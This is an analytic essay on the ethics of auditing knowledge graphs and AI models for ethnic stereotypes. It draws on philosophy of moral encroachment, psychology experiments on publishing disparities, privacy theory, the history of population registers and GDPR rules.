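Moral encroachment is the thesis that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. Its defenders can say that Spencer's belief is unjustified even if it is probably true, because the same probability would justify a belief about the weather but not this one.

In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger asks why we might accept that Alex is guilty because an eyewitness who is 80% reliable says so, when it seems wrong to accept it because 80% of a group Alex belongs to are guilty. Bolinger suggests that the difference may come from what is at stake if we are mistaken, and need not reflect a deep defect in statistical evidence.

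A simple calculation shows how stakes could set a standard. (It is only an illustration, and leaves out the difference between statistics and witnesses.) Let p be the probability that a belief is true, and suppose that believing a falsehood is c times as bad as missing a truth. The expected cost of believing is (1 − p)c, and the expected cost of not believing is p, so we should believe only if

p > c / (1 + c)

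If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough. If a false belief is nine times as bad, we need more than 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99%. But nobody knows how to measure c for a belief about someone's ethnicity and job, and by choosing a large enough c we could reject almost any statistic we disliked.

Sarah Moss, another defender of moral encroachment, recommends keeping in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics about their group. Past discrimination can seem to leave us with evidence for beliefs that morality forbids. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, uses the thesis to remove this apparent conflict, since if the moral stakes raise the standard of evidence, those beliefs were never justified.

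Spencer could respond by claiming only that the diner will probably tip badly. Some defenders of moral encroachment limit it to outright belief, so it does not apply to this more cautious claim. Others extend it to probabilities, but then they have to explain why the chance that something is true should depend on whether it is insulting.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner argues we don't need a special moral standard for justifying beliefs. She defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. According to a summary of her argument in Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), racist beliefs either lack evidential support or come from mistakes in statistical reasoning.

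Spencer's evidence, for example, is a difference between averages, which may be a poor guide to how any one diner tips. Suppose that nine out of ten people in one group tip 16% and the tenth tips nothing, while everyone in another group tips 15%. The first group has the lower average, at 14.4%, although nine out of ten of its members tip more than anyone in the second. Spencer would need to rule out a pattern like this before drawing his conclusion.

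Another easy mistake is to confuse the percentage of a group who have a trait with the percentage of people with that trait who belong to the group. In one of Basu's cases, police officers hear that 92% of the Black residents of their area have open arrest warrants. She says in a footnote that she based the number loosely on a federal investigation of Ferguson, Missouri, in which, as she reports it, 92% of the residents with warrants were Black. The two percentages can be very different. Of the 42 economists in the two groups compared in the 2019 audit, 27 (64%) were Jewish, but only 1.7% of the Jewish people were economists. Someone who confuses the two will think that Dora is probably an economist, and Gardiner can explain that error without mentioning morality.

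The philosopher Tamar Gendler, in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), is less optimistic. She gives the example of John Hope Franklin, a distinguished Black historian, who was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men she could have met there worked for the club. If she had ignored this fact, she would have neglected relevant evidence, but by relying on it she insulted Franklin. Gendler thinks that in a society structured by race, people who want to be both fair and accurate must either ignore certain base rates or keep working to suppress the associations that those base rates create.

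*Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* discusses the same problem, which arises when stereotypes reflect real differences between groups, for example in wealth. But using an accurate stereotype does not always make a judgement more accurate. In *Introduction to the book symposium*, Trakas (2025) describes Puddifoot's view that this depends on several factors, not only on whether the stereotype is accurate and the other evidence is ambiguous. If a recruiter who knows the statistics about Jewish economists pays less attention to Dora's years as a dentist, a true statistic has made the recruiter's judgement worse. Gendler's dilemma is therefore real but probably less common than it seems.

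### Where a correct figure stops applying

Anyone who learns a statistic also forms some idea, often without noticing, of where else it holds. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) therefore distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is how far we can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. A person can have the right number but be wrong about where it applies, and will then make systematic mistakes when reasoning from it.

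The flaw can affect beliefs about any subject. About 20% of the people in Wikidata are researchers, by the count described earlier, but that figure would be far too high as an estimate for people in general.

The mistake is less obvious for Jewish economists but just as large. If 1.7% of the world's roughly 16 million Jews were economists, there would be about 270,000 Jewish economists. The US government counts fewer than 20,000 economist jobs in the country, excluding university teachers. The 1.7% describes only people who have an entry and an ethnicity label, and it may not hold for Jewish people in the same graph who have no label.

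Munton also cares about the conditions a statistic depends on. The share of Jews in a trade has varied with whether governments allowed them to enter it. A reader who expects the figure to be the same in every country and century mistakes a result of history for a fact about Jews, even if she has never thought about essences.

Munton's account fits encyclopaedic data best, because it describes a mistake that readers of an audit are likely to make, extending a figure beyond the encyclopaedia. It also suggests a remedy, printing the population next to the percentage. But it does not by itself explain why the mistake seems worse when made about Jews than about bus passengers. For that we need something like Blum's attention to history, or the moral stakes.

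### Which beliefs are at fault?

One inference avoids all the statistical mistakes above. Suppose we pick two people at random from the 2019 data, one labelled Jewish and one labelled African American, and learn that exactly one of them is an economist. The probability that it is the Jewish person is about 95%. Both people come from the data that the statistic describes, so this inference does not apply the statistic beyond that data.

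None of the philosophers here was writing about knowledge graphs, but their views imply roughly these verdicts:

| Belief | Who would find fault with it |
|---|---|
| 1.7% of the people labelled Jewish in this copy of Wikidata are economists | Nobody |
| About 1.7% of all Jews are economists | Gardiner and Munton |
| Jews are economists | Blum, Gardiner and Munton, and also Beeghly if the idea helps people to control or exclude Jews |
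| Dora is an economist, because she is Jewish | All of them, though Enoch and Spectre would deny that the belief itself wrongs her |
| The Jewish person in the random pair is the economist | Possibly Basu and Bolinger |

An auditor's belief about the data is blameless, but the auditor can still be at fault for printing it. Blum thinks that people who express a stereotype without believing it, for instance in a joke, bear some responsibility for helping to keep it in circulation, unless they repudiate it. By that standard, an auditor who calls the association with "economist" a stereotype and explains the libel behind it is much less open to blame than one who prints the list without comment.

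The random pair is harder to judge. It is hard to see what two people could complain about if they are only anonymous records in a puzzle. A complaint is more plausible if they are guests at a dinner, but the 95% doesn't apply to them because they were not drawn from Wikidata. So in most everyday situations we can reject the belief on ordinary evidential grounds, without deciding whether Basu is right.

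Link prediction is an exception because it makes guesses about named people in the graph. Suppose that a living person labelled Jewish has no recorded occupation, and that a program suggests "economist" partly because of the label. Such suggestions might usually be right. The program has no beliefs that could wrong him, but an editor who accepts the suggestion does, and she would be publishing a guess based partly on his ethnicity. Basu could say that she wrongs him even if the guess is correct. Gardiner could accept a belief that he is probably an economist, but still object to entering it as a fact. The editor can avoid the question by looking up his occupation.

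## Does publishing the associations reinforce stereotypes?

An auditor publishes a table of associations so that engineers can correct a model, but other readers may remember only the stereotype that Jews are economists. Psychologists have run experiments relevant to how often this happens, using search results, prison statistics, news about an illness and imaginary sea creatures. Some of these resemble a table of association scores more than others.

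Perhaps the closest evidence comes from a study of image searches, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). Kay, Matuszek and Munson asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Later they showed the same people search results with an altered proportion of women, and asked again. On average, the new estimates moved only about 7% of the way towards the proportion shown. Someone who first estimated 50%, then saw results in which 10% of the workers were women, would on average have lowered her estimate to about 47%.

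Most people have met enough men and women at work to have a view before they see any pictures, but few know how many Sorbs are farmers, so a table of associations might influence them more. But the pictures came without criticism, whereas an auditor presents the associations as a fault in the model.

### Prisons and petitions

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, used a real petition to test whether figures on inequality persuade the public to act, as campaigners often assume. At a train station near San Francisco, an experimenter showed each of 62 white voters a 40-second video of 80 prisoners' mug shots. For some voters, 25% of the faces were Black, roughly the proportion in California's prisons. For others it was 45%, roughly the proportion among people imprisoned under the state's three-strikes law, which could mean a life sentence for a third offence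 as minor as shoplifting.

The experimenter then offered the voters a petition to soften the law. Of those who had seen fewer Black faces, 52% signed, compared with 27% of the others. The two groups did not differ in how harsh they thought the law was, and on average they thought it too harsh.

That is a large effect, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 people and 9 of 33, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 48 percentage points. If one of the 15 had declined to sign, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold.

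The second experiment was larger and used statistics instead of faces. Some of the 164 white New Yorkers who took part read that 40.3% of the state's prisoners were Black, and the others read that 60.3% were. Hetey and Eberhardt then asked whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk, a programme under which the police stopped and searched hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them Black or Latino. A third of the first group said they would have, compared with 12% of the second. The interval for this difference runs from about 9 to 34 points. The second group was also more worried about crime, and Hetey and Eberhardt think this fear partly explains the effect.

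Everyone in both experiments saw a disparity, and the experiments compared a milder one with a starker one. The results are therefore of little help in deciding whether an auditor should publish a disparity at all. They are more relevant to an auditor who publishes an exaggerated one, which is easy to do with association scores.

There appears to be no direct replication, and similar findings have a mixed record. Peffley and Hurwitz reported in 2007 that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they heard that it fell disproportionately on Black people. *Revisiting white backlash* repeated that experiment with nearly three times as many participants and did not find the effect. It concluded that attitudes had changed since the original study, that the effect had never been as robust as people assumed, or both. McCarthy ran four experiments to test a separate finding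 from 2014, that Americans become more conservative when they learn about the country's changing racial make-up, and found no such relationship. According to the summary of criminal justice research in *Structurally unjust* (2024), white Americans who see figures on racial disparities without context sometimes become more punitive and sometimes do not change their views.

### News about an illness

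In the autumn of 2020, Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, gave 1,505 white Americans one of three articles about COVID-19. One did not mention race. Another described the higher rates of infection and death among racial minorities, and a third added that long-standing inequalities, such as poorer access to health care, had contributed to them. The participants then rated their support for precautions such as compulsory masks on a scale from 1 to 5:

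| Article | Average support |
|---|---|
| No mention of race | 4.29 |
| Racial disparities | 4.15 |
| Racial disparities and their causes | 4.05 |

Both articles about race lowered support slightly. The larger drop, 0.24, was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most participants evidently still supported the precautions.

The larger drop is probably also an overestimate. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues adjusted for how much each participant knew about the causes of the disparities. But reading the third article raised this knowledge by an average of 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and people who knew more tended to support precautions more. The adjustment therefore removes a good effect of the article and leaves the bad one. In the same researchers' earlier survey of 498 people, each additional point of knowledge was associated with 0.30 more support. If that figure also holds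 here, the good effect was about 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.08, and the real drop was nearer 0.16.

Explaining the causes did not help, which is the more discouraging result for auditors. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues had hoped it would increase support. Instead, support was slightly lower with the explanation than without it, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They suggest that a few sentences on inequality can't replace a real understanding of it, and that the explanation may have persuaded white readers that the disease would go on affecting mainly other people.

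That second mechanism has no obvious counterpart in an audit of occupations. Learning that a model associates economists with Jews does not make a reader feel safer or less inclined to wear a mask. Prison statistics affect readers through fear of crime, which might matter for the entry "terrorist" but hardly for "linguist". Both studies also mainly measured support for policies, and a change in that support need not mean that anyone came to believe a stereotype.

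The averages may also hide opposite reactions. *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* describes an experiment by Harell and Lieberman in which information about the disparities lowered support for precautions among white Americans with racially biased views and raised it among those with less bias. In *White Americans' reactions to racial disparities in COVID-19*, Stephens-Dougan (2022) also looked for the effect among prejudiced readers, and Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues cite the results as showing the same drop in support. If audits work in the same way, the damage depends heavily on who sees the table, which might do no harm at a conference on knowledge graphs but a good deal on a forum for antisemites.

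### What stays in the memory

Readers may remember a published percentage as a generalisation about the whole group. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, cite experiments in which people who had learned a statement with a quantity in it, such as "some" or "most", often remembered it as a generic statement, with no quantity, and made the opposite mistake less often. "1.7% of the people labelled Jewish are economists" could similarly become "Jews are economists". The paper also cites a study in which people's expectations about whether a particular lawyer was greedy depended less on what share of lawyers they thought were greedy than on whether they agreed that "lawyers are greedy". So even a reader who remembers the 1.7% correctly may not use it when judging an individual Jewish person.

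Rothermund and Deutsch's experiments suggest that a ranking by difference is an especially risky format. In the first, 219 participants read about eight Aquarids and eight Neptunians, two imaginary kinds of sea creature, one kind at a time and in either order. Each creature had three traits, such as creativity. Some traits occurred in both kinds and others in only one, and a trait could belong to 25%, 50% or 75% of a kind. Afterwards the participants said whether they agreed with sentences such as "Neptunians are creative".

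Participants accepted such a sentence more readily if the trait was distinctive (only one kind had it), but only for the kind they had met second. Two further experiments, with 248 and 249 participants, gave the same result for the second kind. Rothermund and Deutsch attribute this to people learning about a second group by noticing how it differs from the first. They point out that most people get to know their own group and the majority before they learn about minorities.

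A ranking by association score also favours distinctive occupations over shared ones. If the finding carries over, an auditor who prints the top twenty is picking out the facts that readers will most easily turn into generics. It may well not carry over, because the participants had no earlier opinions about Neptunians, all the traits in the first experiment were pleasant, and participants saw no percentages and were not told that the pattern was a bias.

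In the first two experiments, more than 60% of the participants accepted the generics even for traits that only a quarter of the creatures had. In the third, participants first had to say whether they could recall at least one creature with the trait, and acceptance was much lower. The question may have made them think about how many creatures had the trait. If so, asking readers of an audit to look at the counts before the ranking might have a similar effect.

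Readers who come away with a generic may also come to see a group's traits as innate. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, read people a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies. Four-year-olds and adults who heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", were more likely to think that Zarpies were born with their traits than those who heard the same facts about individual Zarpies. Parents whom the researchers had led to think this way about Zarpies used more generics when they talked to their children, so the belief could pass between generations. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) reviews further experiments in which generics passed on stereotypes about groups.

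Later work suggests that the effect of a generic statement depends on the kind of trait it describes. In Noyes and Keil (2019), *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, generics strengthened belief in a group essence only when they described biological properties, not cultural ones. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020) tested 240 American children and found that generics always led them to think a group's traits were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while older children attributed them to upbringing or essence depending on the kind of trait.

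Occupations are closer to cultural traits than to biological ones, so "Jews are economists" may be less likely to suggest that Jews share an essence than the Zarpie experiment implies. But the groups in these studies were invented, and readers already know theories about Jews and money, some of which claim the connection is hereditary.

### "Everybody does it"

Auditors often begin by saying that stereotypes are widespread, in society and in the data. This warning may also lead readers to think that stereotyping is normal. *Condoning stereotyping?* (Duguid and Thomas-Hunt, 2015) found in several experiments that people who read that stereotyping is very common expressed more stereotypes than people who read that it is rare. In one experiment, they also expressed more than people who read nothing about it. Working professionals who read that stereotyping is very common were less willing to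 work with someone who did not conform to a stereotype.

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, men who learned that most people try to overcome their stereotypes behaved more fairly than men who got no message.

An audit describes a model's associations rather than the behaviour of the reader's peers, so it may have less effect on what people consider normal. But the remedy takes only one sentence about people who are trying to do better. After reporting that a model links "economist" with "Jewish", the auditor could truthfully add that engineers are testing ways to remove such links and that Wikidata's editors regularly delete unsourced ethnicity labels.

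### Hostile readers and language models

Extremists do cite research. The white supremacist who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 cited genetics papers in the document he posted online. His case doesn't show how often such reuse happens or whether the papers changed anyone's mind. Antisemites have claimed for centuries that Jews control money, and they don't need an association score to repeat it.

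A published table could lend authority to an existing stereotype, because a claim attributed to a study of Wikidata sounds more credible than a slur. People can also easily share a screenshot of twenty rows without the paragraph explaining that the associations are a fault. For a group like the Sorbs, about whom most people outside Germany have no opinion, the table could even introduce readers to a new stereotype. Auditors should therefore be careful with obscure groups as well as with notorious stereotypes.

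Publishing the associations could also affect language models, which are trained partly on scientific papers. A paper that prints "Jewish" next to "economist" adds another example of the two words occurring together. Criticising the association a page later would make little difference to a word embedding, but a modern language model can take much more of the surrounding text into account. In either case, one paper is a tiny part of the training data, so its direct effect is probably negligible unless other websites copy the table many times.

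A more immediate concern is that people ask chatbots to summarise papers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Three of the models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, made broader claims than the original in 26 to 73% of cases, and most of the ten overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

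Summaries of an audit can leave out the details that stop a result from being a stereotype, such as "in this copy of Wikidata", "among people with a label" or "compared with African Americans". The chatbots in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be more careful. But journalists and other researchers also leave out details when they summarise.

### When publishing leads to a correction

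An auditor can weigh these risks against a well-known success. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to about 35%, and the researchers named the companies. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

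The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and the three companies might have improved their programs anyway. Still, the timing and the contrast with the other two make it likely that the publicity helped. Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that a program misjudges darker-skinned women a third of the time reflects badly on the program and gives readers no new idea about the women. A list of the most "Jewish" occupations is a different sort of result, because it states the stereotype itself and embarrasses nobody in particular.

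Auditors of knowledge graphs can often publish a system's error rates instead of the associations themselves. If Fisher and colleagues' hypothetical fact checker wrongly rejects true statements about Muslim economists more often than about Catholic ones, the auditor can publish the two error rates. Readers would learn that the checker is unfair to Muslims without learning anything about Muslims except that some are economists.

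### How to print the results

Sometimes the association itself is the finding, and then the form matters. Here is one result from the 2019 audit in four versions, all of them compatible with the data:

| Printed result | What readers cannot tell from it |
|---|---|
| Top Jewish professions: economist | The source, the comparison group and the size of the difference |
| Economist: 0.104 | Whether 0.104 is a lot, and how many people it concerns |
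| Economists are 18 times as common among Jews as among African Americans | That economists are rare in both groups, and that the figures come from Wikidata |
| In one copy of Wikidata, 27 of the 1,588 people labelled Jewish and 15 of the 16,280 labelled African American were economists | Who applied the labels, and whether the difference exists anywhere else |

The last version is the longest and the hardest to turn into a slogan. Its denominators let readers see that nearly everyone in both groups does something else, and they make scrutiny possible. There is some evidence that exact figures make people better informed. Hetey and Eberhardt's Californians, who had watched the video with 25% Black faces, estimated that 53% of the state's prisoners were Black. The New Yorkers who had read the figure of 40.3% estimated 47%, much closer to what they had been told. But the starker figure still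 made the New Yorkers less willing to sign the petition. Denominators can correct a false belief about the size of a difference, but auditors shouldn't expect them to change readers' views beyond that.

Naming the dataset also takes little effort. Summaries tend to lose qualifications, so the words "in one copy of Wikidata" belong in the same sentence as the number or in the table's heading, not in a section on limitations. However, a developer can use the phrase as an excuse, saying that the problem concerns an old copy of somebody else's data. The auditor can prevent this by repeating the test on the developer's current system.

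The evidence on printing causes next to the figures is mixed. Doing so did not help with COVID-19 figures, but in *Consequences of Internal, Behavioral, and Societal Information*, children felt most positive towards prisoners when told that society was the reason for their imprisonment, and least positive when told that the reason was their moral character. The children learned nothing else about why these people were in prison, while the COVID-19 article added a general remark to alarming figures. A specific cause, such as the laws that barred Jews from many trades, may therefore work better than a sentence about "historical inequalities", although neither study tested this.

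If the auditor knows what causes an association, the explanation is worth including, because it is true and readers would otherwise invent one. Often the auditor doesn't know. Fisher and colleagues could not say why the model associated publishing with Jews, and admitting that was better than offering a plausible story about Jewish literary culture.

Rothermund and Deutsch propose another remedy, challenging the idea that a trait is distinctive. One would tell people that members of other professions are greedy too, rather than that few lawyers are greedy. An auditor could do something similar by printing each group's most common occupations beside its most distinctive ones. In an encyclopaedia, the most common occupations are likely to be similar for most groups, with many writers, politicians and researchers in each. Rothermund and Deutsch's proposal follows from the sea-creature experiments,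 but they did not test it on real stereotypes.

The most drastic change is to replace the ranked list with a summary score, such as the total demographic parity distance. A score of 0.10 can't be turned into a slogan, but it also hides which associations a model has learned. Suppose one model predicts "linguist" for 7% of Jewish people and 2% of others, and predicts "teacher" less often for Jewish people by the same margin. Another model does the same with "banker" in place of "linguist". If their other predictions do not differ between the groups, both models score 0.10, since each has two differences of 0.05. Only the second has learned an association that resembles the old libel about Jewish bankers, and outsiders who see only the scores cannot tell which model that is.

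A summary also hides mistakes in the audit. Readers can see the problems with the restaurateurs and the publishers in the 2019 paper only because Fisher and colleagues printed the occupations with their counts.

As a compromise, the auditor can put the summary score and a few well-supported examples in the paper, explaining the harm in each example, and put the full table in a separate file that other researchers can download. A determined antisemite could still get the table, but it is less likely that people will casually screenshot it. The auditor could also give the file only to people who ask for it and explain what they want it for. That would keep out more hostile readers, but it would also let her turn away critics, and a Sorb would need her permission to see what the model had learned about Sorbs.

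## Does it matter that the personal data are already public?

Hanka Brusk's ethnic group appears on a website that anyone can read. An auditor who counts the Sorbs there can argue that she takes nothing private from Hanka, because any stranger could look up the same information and the results contain no names. American rules for research on people reflect a version of this argument. They generally exempt studies of identifiable information that is already public, so a university's ethics board would probably not review an audit of Wikidata in detail.

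The argument that the data are already public is a good one if Hanka writes a newspaper column about being a Sorb, but not if an editor guessed it from her surname and her parents' village. Even if those facts were public, the editor's conclusion was not public until he entered it. Wikidata's licence, which lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose, does not help the auditor either, because it waives the contributors' copyright and Hanka's complaint is not about copyright.

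### Where the information came from

Some uses of a fact may be unacceptable even if Hanka disclosed it herself. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has studied this problem, which she calls "privacy in public", since the 1990s. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposes that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover what it is appropriate to reveal there and who may pass it on to whom. On her account, breaking them violates privacy even if the information was never secret.

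Suppose a parish newsletter mentions Hanka's election to the church council. The parish is telling its members, for the purposes of parish life, that Hanka is a Lutheran. When an editor adds "Lutheranism" to her Wikidata entry, the information stays the same, but the sender, audience and purpose change. Nissenbaum (2010) writes in *Privacy in Context* that what people care about most is "not simply restricting the flow of information but ensuring that it flows appropriately".

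The theory builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society has separate spheres, each with its own rules for distributing goods. Walzer thought it unjust, for instance, when people could use money to obtain public office. Similarly, Hanka's religion may matter when her parish chooses a council, but it should not influence a recruiter's software.

Deciding which norms apply to an encyclopaedia is harder. Biographical dictionaries have recorded people's religion for centuries, and someone who discusses her faith with a journalist expects strangers to read about it. Contextual integrity also favours existing customs, so almost any new use of data looks suspect at first. But Nissenbaum accepts a new practice if it serves the values at stake better than the old one. An auditor could say that finding bias is such a practice. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the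 audit is acceptable, but it explains why the fact that the data were already public is not a complete answer.

It also distinguishes the editor's conduct from the auditor's. The editor publishes the fact that Hanka is a Lutheran, while the auditor only counts her and, if the working data stay private, reveals nothing about her to anyone. Hanka then has a much weaker complaint against the auditor than against the editor.

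### From scattered facts to a sortable list

In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI did not have to release a man's criminal record to journalists, even though much of the information in such records is public somewhere. The court saw a vast difference between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary held in one place.

The difference is even larger for Wikidata. At two minutes per biography, someone working full time would need more than a century to read about the 6.5 million people in Kronk's download and write down the Sorbs. A short query returns the people labelled as Sorbs in seconds, and it can sort them by birthplace, employer or occupation. The query makes an impractical task easy without changing how public any individual fact is.

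In 2011, such a list caused a dispute in France. Apple was selling an iPhone app called "Juif ou pas Juif?" ("Jew or Not Jew?") for 0.79 euros that let users check whether a celebrity or other public figure was Jewish. *Apple cuts French App Store's 'Jew Or Not Jew' App* (2011) reports that the campaign group SOS Racisme argued that the app broke France's strict laws against compiling people's personal details without their consent. The developer, Johann Levy, who is Jewish, told reporters that he wanted Jews to feel proud when they saw that a businessman or celebrity was Jewish too. According to JTA (2011), a Jewish news agency, he could in theory have faced five years in prison and a fine of about $412,000.

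AFP's *Apple drops 'Jew or not Jew' iPhone app* (2011) reports that the list had 3,500 names. Levy had classified each person as Jewish through their mother, "half-Jewish" through their father, or a convert. JTA adds that the list included the president, Nicolas Sarkozy, a Catholic with one Jewish-born grandparent. So the list had the same problems with ascribed identity as Wikidata.

Apple removed the app from its French store in September and from its other European stores in October, and by late November it was gone worldwide. One anti-racism group also wanted Apple to delete it from buyers' phones. Apple's lawyers replied that this would violate the buyers' property rights, according to the legal commentary *Juif or not Juif?* (Cuniberti, 2011). The groups dropped their demands once the app had disappeared, so these cases did not establish whether a developer can defend such a list by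 saying that its contents were already public.

Levy's customers used his app to find out whether a particular person was a Jew, and anyone can look this up on Wikidata for free. The 2019 audit included 1,588 people labelled Jewish, almost half as many as Levy's list, but Fisher and colleagues published only totals, such as how many of these people were economists.

Even when personal data are already public, an auditor can add to the risk by publishing her working data so that others can check her results. If Wikidata's editors deleted someone's ethnicity label at that person's request, the label would remain in the auditor's file and in every copy of it. Old copies of Wikidata would also contain the label, but they are huge and harder to search than a spreadsheet of people by ethnicity.

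### Registers and persecution

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes ten cases in which officials used population data for serious human rights abuses, or tried to develop the data in ways that made such use likely. Six concern the Holocaust.

The Dutch case is the most instructive because the register began as a harmless project. In 1938 the head of the Dutch statistical office reported on a new system that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave", and promised it would simplify local government and help social research. Germany invaded in 1940. By early 1941 the official in charge of the register had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies, which helped the occupiers find people to deport to the death camps.

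About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. The register can't explain the whole of that difference, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or escape. A comparison within the Netherlands is more convincing. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registering. (Refugees from Germany may also have been quicker to recognise the danger.)

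In the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda registered people as "Hutu" or "Tutsi", fixing what had been rather loose categories. Local offices were still sending monthly lists and totals by ethnicity to the capital when the genocide began in 1994, and the killers used the information. Seltzer and Anderson note that researchers had yet to work out in detail what role it played.

Wikidata is a poor substitute for registers like these. It covers few people and seldom gives their home address or ethnic group. A government that wanted to persecute a minority would usually have better information. But Wikidata does cover prominent people, who are often early targets. Before invading Poland in 1939, the German police prepared a book listing roughly 61,000 Poles to arrest, including politicians, scholars and priests. In 1940 two Nazi officials published the *Lexikon der Juden in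 der Musik*, an encyclopaedia of Jewish musicians, so that concert organisers would know whose work to exclude. It combined an ethnic label with an occupation, much as a Wikidata query can.

A public graph can also hold information that the state has chosen not to keep. Officials in Saxony are not allowed to check whether Hanka is a Sorb, but they can read her entry. A government can also destroy its own register, as some Dutch officials and resistance members tried to do, but nobody can delete every copy of Wikidata.

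Legal promises offer limited protection in an emergency. Seltzer and Anderson describe how the US Congress set aside the confidentiality of the census in both world wars. In the twentieth-century cases they studied, ideology seemed to matter less than professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. Several of the officials involved were respected statisticians who saw a chance to extend their work.

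### Harm without names

Removing the names reduces these dangers but doesn't end them. Two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Census Bureau released the first of several sets of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which the army could use to find people without knowing their names. It also sent a senior statistician to help with the removal and internment. The bureau has denied that it also handed over names, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that it did.

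Seltzer and Anderson call figures for such small areas mesodata. Microdata identify individuals, and macrodata are totals for cities, regions or countries. Macrodata are usually of little use for rounding people up, but they can be used for propaganda. Wikidata's ethnicity labels are microdata, and a table of association scores is macrodata. Someone couldn't use the table to find Hanka, but could use it to argue that Sorbs have no place in banking.

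The idea that a group can have a claim of this kind is called group privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that data protection focuses too much on individuals, because many users of data are interested in people only as members of a type. Individual consent does not solve the problem, because even if every Sorb in Wikidata agreed to the audit, the published ranking would still affect the tens of thousands of Sorbs who are not in Wikidata and never agreed to it.

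In practice, someone would have to speak for the group. An auditor could consult the Domowina, the Sorbs' umbrella association, but nobody has comparable standing to speak for all Muslims or all Jews, let alone for people who reject the label. Leaders who could veto research could also suppress evidence that their members face discrimination or that some members mistreat others, so it seems more sensible to consult groups without giving them a veto.

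### What the GDPR forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exemption for public information. Downloading, storing and sorting Hanka's entry all count as processing her personal data. Article 9 generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief, which are special category data, unless an exception applies. Two exceptions matter most to an auditor.

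The first exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Advocate General Rantos (2024) advised the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that the data must be manifestly public and that the person concerned must have made them so. An editor's statement in Wikidata can be manifestly public without the person having made it so. Wikidata accepts a scholarly consensus as proof of ethnicity, but scholars can't make Hanka's ethnicity public on her behalf for the purposes of Article 9. An interview in which she calls herself a Sorb would probably qualify, so the auditor would have to check the references.

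The case that Rantos was advising on shows how narrow the exception is. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and objected to Facebook using data about him for advertising. The technology lawyers' society SCL explains in *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* that the CJEU thought he might have made the fact manifestly public, and left that question to the Austrian courts. But the CJEU held in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that the statement did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertising. By analogy, Hanka's interview might let an auditor use what she said there, but not a program's guess based on her surname and school.

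The second exception covers scientific research and statistics, and is more useful for an academic audit. It is not automatic. The processing must be necessary and proportionate, and it must rest on EU or national law that provides safeguards. Germany's federal law, for instance, lets researchers use special category data without consent if their interest considerably outweighs that of the people concerned. It also tells them to anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. (State universities generally come under the laws of their own states.)

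Replacing names with codes, a common safeguard, achieves little here because anyone could quickly identify Hanka by searching Wikidata for her date of birth, birthplace and occupation. Limiting who can open the file protects her better. The auditor would normally also have to tell people that she is using their data, but research is exempt where this would take disproportionate effort, and a public notice may be enough.

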